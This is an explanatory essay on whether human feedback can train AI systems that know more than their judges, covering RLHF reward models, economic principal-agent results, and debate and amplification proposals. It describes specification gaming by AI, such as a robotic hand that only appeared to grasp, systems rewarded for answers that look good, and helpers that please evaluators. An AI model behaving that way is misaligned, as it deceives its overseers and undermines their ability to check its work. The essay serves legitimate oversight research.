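# Can human feedback train AI systems that know more than their evaluators?

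## How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each output a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a rule. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple rule based on the robot's sensors would often reward behaviour its owner didn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, their paper, describes a method that instead shows people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, asks which clip is better, and trains a second model to learn the reward function from their answers. Within a few years, AI companies had made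 RLHF the usual way to turn a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in detail for InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A person who ranks answers is the judge, whose verdict decides the reward. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs in which one answer is rated better than the other.

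OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a copy of a language model whose last layer returns a single number instead of words. In the final step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. No person read the answers at this stage, because reinforcement learning needs far more scored examples than people can supply. In the 2017 experiments, people saw less than 1% of what the system did.

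Developers ask people to compare answers because comparing is easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Anyone who follows the news could have made that choice without deciding how many points out of ten each reply deserved.

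To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, judges should be equally likely to prefer either. If A leads by 1 point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95%. Training works backwards from the judges' actual choices to find the scores that make those choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore describes the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The formula does not include whether an answer is true. *A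 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the model approximates human preferences and that the true reward stays unobserved.

In the final step, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point. A number usually written τ or β sets the penalty's weight. Without this restraint, the system would drift towards odd outputs on which the reward model is mistaken (over-optimisation, which a later section covers). Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the system directly from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that direct preference optimization rests on the same preference formula, so flaws in the judges' choices also affect it.

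The procedure works well on common requests to an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that 85% of the time, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### When judges prefer the wrong answer

Suppose that a prompt asks a medical question. Answer A is wrong and persuasive, answer B is right and hesitant, and judges choose A 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which gives

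r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The wrong answer now has the higher score. After 100 comparisons, the 95% range for the gap between the two scores runs from barely above zero to about 0.8. After 10,000 comparisons, it has narrowed to between 0.37 and 0.45. The additional 9,900 labels tell the developer more precisely how often judges wrongly prefer answer A, but nothing about medicine.

Training can then enlarge the mistake. Liu and colleagues set out that, under the penalty described above, the optimal system multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ). If both answers were equally likely at the start and τ is 1, the system gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, as often as the judges chose it. If τ is 0.1, a weaker penalty, the wrong answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the right one, and the system gives it 98% of the time.

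Random errors do much less harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip. Those random answers are equally likely to favour either clip. Even if judges tossed a coin on half of all comparisons and chose correctly on the rest, they would pick the right answer 75% of the time, and its score would be about 1.1 points higher than the wrong answer's. Random error makes this lead smaller and the estimate noisier, but more labels reduce the noise.

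Systematic error biases many judges in the same direction. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most judges share this habit, adding more judges reinforces the error. When 101 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong one, the majority is wrong just as often.

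Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a related distinction between tractable problems and fundamental ones, which can't be fully solved without a method that is no longer RLHF. They count mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. They count as fundamental that people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well and that people can be misled. Haste can also push everyone the same way, so this distinction does not exactly match the one between random and systematic error. They mention that judges who had to pick text that satisfied certain constraints may come to favour evasive answers, because these break no rules. A developer can correct such a bias by giving judges more time, better instructions or access to sources, but not by collecting more judgements under the same conditions.

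Nor does agreement among judges reveal which sort of error is present. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Judges who each pick the right answer 84% of the time would agree at roughly that rate, and so would judges who each pick the wrong answer 84% of the time. To tell these cases apart, someone needs the ground truth, the correct answer established by a route that does not pass through the judges. (Some disagreement is no error at all, of course. Two people can want different things from a poem or a piece of advice, and a single score then records a compromise that depends on whom the developer happened to ask.)

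### Recognising work one could not produce

In RLHF, human judges can often reward behaviour that they could not produce themselves. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to perform backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Almost anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip, even though hardly anyone could work out the sequence of joint forces that produces one. Similarly, Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that a software bug may be very hard to find but should be much easier to confirm once somebody points it out. He described the idea that evaluating is easier than generating as the common theme of most plans for supervising stronger systems.

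How much easier it is to judge work than to do it depends on the task. The gap is widest when the judge can see everything that makes the work good, as in a completed sudoku. It narrows when the judge sees only part of what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The judges watched flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a system to play the video game Qbert, but it never learned to beat the first level. They suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

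People can misjudge an answer even when they have all the material they need. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. A summary can be fluent and accurate line by line but leave out a crucial fact. Nothing in the summary reveals the omission, so to notice it the judge has to know the source about as well as a good summariser would. Judging the summary then takes nearly as much work as writing one. In July 2024, Leike thought that hired judges could still usually tell whether a chatbot's reply was good, but he expected that to stop being true.

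A system can surpass its evaluator in at least three ways, and each calls for a different kind of help. Ought, a research group that studied how to delegate thinking to experts and machines, wrote in *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* that people turn to experts because experts have "more knowledge, context, or capacity" than the person asking.

In the simplest case, the expert knows more facts than the judge, as when an eye surgeon knows complication rates of laser surgery that the patient doesn't know. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the expert knows and what the judge knows or can find out in the time allowed. In this example, the gap can shrink a good deal if the patient gets a reliable source and an afternoon to read it.

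An advantage in reasoning is harder to overcome than an advantage in information. Two chess players see the same board, but the weaker one still cannot see why a quiet move wins. More information would not help that player. Someone would have to break the argument into steps short enough to follow, and it is an open question how often that is possible.

A system may also produce more than a judge can read. Suppose it writes 10,000 pages, any one of which a careful reader could check, and one page contains a disastrous error. A judge who reads 100 pages at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, even when they are serious.

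A strong system may well combine all three advantages, but experiments need to treat them separately because a gap in facts is much easier to create than a gap in reasoning, and success with one does not establish success with the other. To create a gap in facts, a researcher can withhold a text from the judge.

### Winning at Go and designing a great board game

None of this matters for checkable tasks, where a test, a proof checker, a game result or some other prompt outcome establishes success instead of a human judge. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, used Go as his example in a 2019 talk. The winner is determined by how much territory each side holds, so a beginner who can count can referee two champions, and a program can surpass every human player without anyone judging its moves. The outcome must be prompt to serve as a reward. Whether a medical decision was wise may become clear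 only after ten years, which is too late.

Stuhlmüller's contrasting example was designing a great board game. He said it should be fun and perhaps also help people get along, but he asked what that would amount to. In an open-ended task like this, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. The same is true of raising the value a company creates for society, rather than its revenue, and of finding a book that will help Bob, rather than persuading him to buy one.

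An open-ended task can always be scored by substituting something measurable. If the task is to design a great game, a designer could count copies sold. Training would then produce games that sell, which overlap only partly with great games. Ought gave the example of Facebook's news feed, which ranked posts by measurable quantities such as time spent on the page because it had no measure of what readers found valuable.

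RLHF uses another substitute, the judge's opinion, which is usually much better than a crude count but is still a substitute. In a remark reproduced by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what looks good to people, and a task such as summarising an article has no obvious equivalent of winning a game. The tasks that depend most on a judge are also the ones where no test will expose the judge's mistakes.

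In 2019, Ought and Paul Christiano, who was first author of the 2017 paper and a member of Ought's board, compared this difficulty to hiring experts who care only about their fee, which depends on how highly the client rates their answers. The client can't check the work, so paying for the answer that looks best gives the experts a reason to make answers look good. A system trained by RLHF is in the experts' position, with reward in place of money. Ought and Christiano argued that if nobody can arrange payment so that such experts really help the client, then training superhuman systems on open-ended tasks will be hard too, because it also relies solely on a score from a judge who knows less than the system.

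## Paying experts whose work cannot be checked: economics since the 1970s

Economists studied clients and self-interested experts long before language models existed. They call the client the principal and the expert the agent, and a principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, note that AI alignment is similar, since both concern how to get agents to try to do what someone else wants. How much a principal can achieve by choosing the right payment depends mostly on what the principal eventually observes.

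### When the outcome arrives later

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. By tomorrow evening the client will know whether it rained, though not whether 70% was the right number. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a penalty for such forecasts: the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who really believes 70% can work out what each report will cost on average:

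Report 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Report 1.0: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

Someone who believes p and reports r expects to lose p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p, so the honest report minimizes the expected loss. Economists call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting honestly but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, and so would do better to claim certainty.

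The client doesn't have to check every forecast. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a small chance of checking multiplies all expected scores by the same number, so the best report stays the same. A funder could ask experts whether ten scientific studies would replicate and get honest answers as long as someone might repeat at least one of them. If the client checks one forecast in ten, honesty in the rain example saves 0.009 on average instead of 0.09, but the client can offset this by raising the stakes tenfold.

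Paying experts for accurate forecasts can fail when the outcome arrives too late or prevents the payment. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay the adviser, who therefore cares only about the case in which it survives and does best to report a probability of zero. For forecasts about the distant future, even a small discount rate makes the eventual payment nearly worthless today. People also don't always report their true beliefs under a proper scoring rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that giving participants information about their incentives could limit truth-telling.

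A scoring rule pays knowledgeable forecasters more on average, but a forecaster's score doesn't show whether they are knowledgeable. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day loses 0.25 a day, whatever the weather. Even the best forecaster of a fair coin loses the same amount, so a client who doesn't know how predictable the subject is can't set a pass mark. A common alternative is to test calibration by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. But where it rains on 30% of days, a person can pass this test by saying 30% every morning, without any information about that day's weather.

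Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this weakness extends beyond calibration. In Sandroni's set-up, a forecaster announces probabilities in each period, one of finitely many outcomes occurs, and a test uses the record of forecasts and outcomes to pass or fail the forecaster. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass with high probability, whatever happens, provided that the test reaches its verdict in finite time and is very unlikely to fail someone who announces the true probabilities. The forecaster must also know how the test works and be free to choose forecasts at random.

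The proof uses an imaginary game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the probabilities that govern the weather. If the opponent had to announce them first, the forecaster could repeat them and usually pass, because the test seldom fails someone who gives the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who may randomise does as well without hearing the opponent's choice as with it. So some random way of choosing forecasts must pass just as often when the opponent announces nothing.

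Eran Shmaya later proved that the same trick works against every Borel test, a class that covers practically any test of predictions against outcomes that someone could write down. There are two ways around this result. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, showed that ignorant forecasters cannot fool some tests, but these tests require predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet observed. On Monday, for example, the forecaster would have to give one forecast for Friday in case Thursday is wet and another in case it is dry. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving computationally difficult problems. This is consistent with Sandroni's theorem, which guarantees that a cheating strategy exists but not that a person or a machine could find it.

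The theorem also concerns only a single forecaster. A client who hires two can compare their penalties on the same days. If one says 50% every day while the other correctly says 70% or 30%, their average penalties are 0.25 and 0.21, and after a few hundred days the gap is unlikely to be luck. All of this still requires the client to see outcomes, which isn't possible for much expert work.

### When the client sees only part of the work

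In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers also encourage curiosity and teach children to speak and write well, but standardised tests measure little of that.

In a simplified version, a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. On a flat salary, she spends 20 hours on test material and 20 on everything else, because the school asked her to. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, only the hours on test material earn her extra money, so she spends all 40 hours on it, even if the bonus is tiny. With more realistic preferences, she would move fewer hours to test material, but she would still move more for a bigger bonus.

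If good test scores can't make up for the loss of everything else, it may be best to pay no bonus for them. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have some measure of performance. Their conclusion depends on measured and unmeasured work competing for the same time or attention. When effort on the measured work makes the rest easier, as when writing careful notes helps a surgeon think, a bonus for it can improve both. They also suggested dividing jobs so that one employee does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary.

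A flat salary works only if employees will do a decent job without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, because a model can't learn which answers are better if every answer gets the same reward. A developer whose judges notice fluent prose but miss omissions has the same problem as the school, but can't respond with a flat salary.

### When the client never learns whether the service was necessary

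In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave an example of a client who can learn little about the quality of an expert's advice, even from the outcome. A surgeon recommends removing a patient's appendix. The operation was right if the appendix was diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way. They used the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a buyer can't evaluate in normal use, and economists now call goods and services with such qualities "credence goods." Many medical treatments and car repairs are credence goods, and the expert who diagnoses the problem usually also sells the solution.

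The seller can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work that was never done. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), worked out when a market would still produce honest service. In their model, customers must be equally likely to need the expensive treatment, value a cure equally, and stay with the expert who diagnosed the problem. Either the customer must also be able to verify which treatment the expert carried out, or the expert must be liable for providing one that works.

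Suppose a minor repair costs a garage €20 and a major repair costs it €60, and customers can see which repair they got. If the garage charges €50 for the minor repair and €90 for the major one, it earns €30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If it charges €50 and €120, it earns €60 on a major repair, so it would recommend one for every car. Customers who understand this will avoid a garage with those prices, so the garage will make more money by equalising its margins.

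Suppose instead that customers can't tell one repair from another, but the mechanic is liable for fixing the car properly. The garage then charges a single price, and the mechanic performs the cheapest repair that works, which is the one the car needs. Customers don't have to understand the diagnosis, only notice whether the car runs. With an open-ended question, there may be no comparable way to tell whether the answer is good.

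In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Some played sellers, who knew whether a customer had a minor or a major problem, and others played customers, who didn't. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to ensure honest service. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability made at most a minor one. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

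In a field experiment published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of the dentists recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, which suggests that spare capacity played a part. An ordinary patient would have had no way to discover this. The researchers could count the bad recommendations only because they had established the state of the patient's teeth beforehand.

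### When there is nothing to compare an answer with except other answers

Sometimes a client can never check answers against an outcome but can ask several people. The simplest scheme is to pay them when they agree. Lehmann describes a computer game that did this to collect labels for images. Two players who couldn't communicate saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. This collects common knowledge but discourages players from using knowledge that others lack. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species.

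Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to correct part of this with a method they called peer prediction. Their example is a product that is good or bad with equal probability. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad, so 65% of experiences are good overall. A bad experience makes it more likely that the product is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A reviewer who is paid for agreeing with the next one should therefore hide the bad experience.

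Peer prediction instead treats each review as a forecast of another reviewer's report. After a good review, the operator of the scheme calculates that the other reviewer has a 71% chance of reporting a good experience, and after a bad review, 54%. The reviewer then receives the logarithm of the probability that the calculation gave to what the other reviewer actually reported. This is another proper scoring rule. For the buyer with the bad experience, the expected scores are:

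Honest review: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

False good review: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Honesty now costs the buyer less, even though the buyer still expects to disagree with most people. Reviewers don't need to understand the calculation, and the operator can add a constant to the scores so that no reviewer owes money. Multiplying the scores gives reviewers a reason to take more care, and a large enough multiple outweighs a bribe of known size.

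These figures assume that the other reviewer is honest. If everyone instead always reports a good experience, each reviewer scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34. Anyone who reports a bad experience scores ln 0.54, or about −0.62, so nobody gains by being the first to be honest. The average score when everyone is honest is about −0.63, so reviewers earn more if they all ignore the product than if they all describe it truthfully. Miller and colleagues recognised the danger of collusion and proposed funding each payment from other reviewers' scores, so that the group can't profit as a whole, and choosing at random which reviewers' reports to compare. They also suggested that an operator who sees suspicious patterns could hire an outside expert to evaluate the product, but this again relies on a trusted judge.

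The operator also needs to know the probabilities in the example. A website with millions of past ratings can estimate them, but for a question that nobody has asked before there may be no such history. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). His method asks people for their own answer and for their estimate of how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate estimates. The rest, the information score, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

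information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of people give an answer that the group predicted at 25%, each of them scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47. If the group predicted the only other answer at 75%, the 60% who chose it score ln 0.8, or about −0.22, although they are the majority.

Honest answers earn more here because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who loved a film may guess that half the audience did, while someone who disliked it may guess a fifth. The person who loved it therefore thinks others underestimate its popularity, and expects "I loved it" to be surprisingly common.

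Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same idea in 2017 to find correct answers that most people miss. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that it isn't also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predict. The method can sometimes correct an error that most judges share, provided that enough people know the truth and know that others don't. MIT's page on the research, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists projects on medical diagnoses, chess, artistic judgements and political forecasts.

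The truth serum also has an equilibrium in which nobody conveys any information. If everyone answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, both answers are as common as people predicted and the information score is ln 1 = 0. One honest participant among the coin-tossers would also score 0. But honest groups earn more on average than groups of coin-tossers, which was not the case in the peer-prediction example.

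Neither scheme works for an expert who knows something that nobody else knows. Suppose one person in 1,000 has discovered the real cause of a disease, and the others predicted that 1% of people would give her answer. Only 0.1% did, so her information score is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If they had predicted 0.01%, she would have scored +2.3. In each case, a crank whose invented answer was equally rare and unexpected would have received the same score as she did. Peer prediction fails for a related reason. It requires an expert's private information to change what she expects someone else to report, which doesn't happen if nobody else has any trace of the discovery.

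A partial knowledge advantage can also distort an expert's report. Miller and colleagues discuss an employee who has an opinion about a project and also some idea of what the boss will think of it. If her pay depends on how well her report predicts the boss's report, no scoring rule can extract her opinion alone, and she becomes at least partly a yes-man. They recommend asking about each kind of information separately, which helps only if the organiser knows what kinds there are.

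Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying people without a ground truth and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". Many are so complicated that researchers struggle to explain them to participants. One of the more encouraging trials Lehmann describes gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some received no incentive for accuracy, some were rewarded by a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes, and some were rewarded for coming close to the predictions of superforecasters, a separate group selected for their forecasting skill. Both rewards made forecasts significantly more accurate, and their effects did not differ significantly. But participants may have assumed that superforecasters were usually right, in which case guessing their predictions was much the same as guessing the truth. The trial shows that a trusted panel's predictions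 can replace the outcome as the basis for rewards, but it is weaker evidence about groups in which no member has more claim to trust than the others.

Lehmann advises against schemes that score participants on other people's reports whenever verification is possible. Under these schemes, a participant has an incentive to be honest only if the others are honest, while a forecaster scored on the actual outcome has that incentive whatever others do.

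### Advisers who care what the client decides

The schemes above assume that experts want only their payment, but a political adviser may also want a particular policy. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses what such an adviser can communicate when the client can't verify anything and talking costs nothing, a situation economists call cheap talk.

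Suppose that the best budget for a project lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the best value but wants the client to spend 10 more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one they want. If the client believed whatever figure the adviser reported, the adviser would add 10 to the best value. A client who knew this would subtract 10, so the adviser would add 20, and so on.

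The adviser can credibly give only vague advice. In the most informative equilibrium of this example, the adviser says "low" if the best budget is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The client responds with 15 or 65, the middle of each range. The dividing line is 30 because when the best budget is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the adviser wanted to overspend by 25 or more, even this advice would not be credible, and the client would do best to ignore it.

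Milgrom and John Roberts reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, experts can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. For example, a seller might have a certificate that grades a used car from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 will show it. A buyer who sees no certificate can then infer that the grade is at most 4, so a seller with a 4 will show it too, and so on down, until a buyer who sees no certificate can infer that the grade is 1. A sufficiently suspicious buyer therefore learns the grade from a single self-interested seller, as long as the buyer knows that the certificate exists and what the seller wants the buyer to believe.

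Less sophisticated buyers can rely on competition instead. If one seller hides a fault, a rival who would profit from exposing it can produce the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires the experts' interests to conflict enough that, whenever the client is about to make a mistake, someone who has the evidence prefers the correct decision. If every seller's cars have the same hidden defect and no seller would gain by mentioning it, competition will not reveal it.

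In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client can't check the expert's claims, whereas in Milgrom and Roberts's, the client can check any evidence that someone presents. A client who can't find a flaw in a contract may still understand it once a rival lawyer points to clause 14. But if it takes a law degree to see why clause 14 is a flaw, the client can't check either lawyer's claims, and Crawford and Sobel's model applies again. Proposals for AI systems to debate each other before a human judge also depend on whether the judge can check what the debaters point out.

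### Did economists have only negative results?

When Christiano published an appeal for support for Ought in 2019, a reader asked whether economists hadn't already studied how to get experts to reveal what they know. A commenter replied that economists had mostly considered cases where the principal can discover the truth or see the outcome, at least in part or at some cost. The commenter knew of no economic work on cases without an external ground truth "except to prove negative results", and doubted that much of the literature would be useful to Ought.

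Taken literally, the claim about negative results is wrong, because peer prediction and the truth serum are positive results for that case and both had existed for 15 years. Miller and colleagues trace the central idea, that a principal can use correlations between people's private information to make them reveal it, to papers from 1979 onwards. Research on credence goods also found conditions under which experts serve customers honestly even when the customers never learn what they needed. In the laboratory, however, the condition that mattered most was liability, which requires someone to see whether the treatment worked.

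The doubt about usefulness is better supported. Ought wanted to know how to reward experts who know far more than the judge. Peer prediction needs several experts with overlapping knowledge, and it helps least with what only one of them knows. Several copies of one AI system would not be an adequate substitute for several experts. Miller and colleagues assume that reviewers' errors are independent once the quality of the product is fixed, but copies of a system make many of the same mistakes. Each copy could predict the others' reports very well, and score highly, even when all of them were wrong.

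## First plans for judging work beyond the judge, 2016 to 2018

AI researchers first treated human judgement as scarce rather than unreliable. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a problem they called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises it as how to use limited human oversight effectively in training. On this view, a person may be able to tell good work from bad but can't look at enough of it.

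The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 greatly reduced the human time needed for oversight. They trained systems on eight simulated robotics tasks without giving them the tasks' true reward functions. For each task, a person compared 700 pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. That comes to about an hour of work per task, whereas scoring everything a system did could have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. But even ten times as many comparisons from the same viewpoint would not have exposed the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

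The term "scalable oversight" first referred to supervising work that is expensive to judge, and later to supervising work that people may be unable to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes the newer meaning to the 2016 paper. The change began in 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to train systems on work that nobody could judge unaided.

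### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or protecting a large computer network. Nobody can take in enough of such a task to judge how well a system does it, and results such as economic growth arrive too slowly to learn from. Their method, iterated amplification, trains a system X to answer questions by giving a person several copies of X as assistants:

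1. The person receives a hard question and asks X a series of easier subquestions.
2. The person combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that it can take over most of this work.
4. X learns to give in one step the answer that the second model reached with X's help.

These steps run continuously. At first X answers at random, so the person can rely only on their own knowledge. Once X has learned to copy the person's simplest answers, the person can use X's answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns. If every question splits into two, ten levels of splitting correspond to a team of about 2,000 people, although each member handles only one question and two answers. The method needs no outside measure of a good answer, because the way the person combines the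 smaller answers sets the standard.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, a table sent each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and X had to work out where a number would end up after up to 64 moves. A question about 64 moves splits into one about the first 32 and another about the next 32. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

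In these experiments, however, a hand-written program took the person's place. The experiments showed that X could learn from a target that changed as X improved, but they did not show that people can split up interesting tasks. Mistakes could also accumulate. Someone who combines answers correctly 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Ought later ran experiments with people to test whether judging can be divided in this way, an approach called factored evaluation.

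### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each answers the same question, and they then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. A system can learn this game by playing against a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, it can give its opening answer without a debate.

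They gave the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who recommend holiday destinations. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or summer temperatures, because each debater picks the point that most damages the other's case. If both debaters are skilled, their choice of arguments is evidence that the ones they left out were weaker.

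Debate also requires less of the judge than amplification does. With amplification, a judge who can only compare two destinations at a time would need about ten levels of subquestions to find the best of 1,000. In a debate, Alice has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob can win by naming a better one.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question and gave several reasons to doubt it. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. The judge also may not understand the point in dispute. Suppose Alice says the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. The debaters may narrow their disagreement to one small inference,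 but the judge might still not know what its terms mean.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed keeping RLHF's reward model but giving the human judge trained agents as helpers. A user first trains agents on tasks simple enough to judge alone. These agents then help the user evaluate the next agent's work, which in turn helps the user judge a harder task. For example, a user who can't judge a plan for a city's bus network could train one agent to estimate journey times and another to summarise residents' complaints, and consult both when comparing plans.

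For this to work, evaluating has to be easier than producing at every stage. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this condition can fail for yes-or-no questions, because an answer of "yes" gives the user nothing to examine. They suggested also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. They presented their proposal as a research direction that might not succeed. A helper that has learned to please the user rather than inform them could distort every later evaluation that relies on it.

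### How much can a weak judge check?

Only the debate proposal included a mathematical argument that a judge could supervise much stronger systems. The argument uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

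Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. By itself, H can answer questions in P. If one agent supplies a solution x and H checks it, together they can answer questions in NP. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to this case. The agent doesn't have to be honest, because H will reject a false solution, but H must be able to recognise a true one. If a second agent can reply with an objection y, Alice can defend a claim about question q when

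there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = true.

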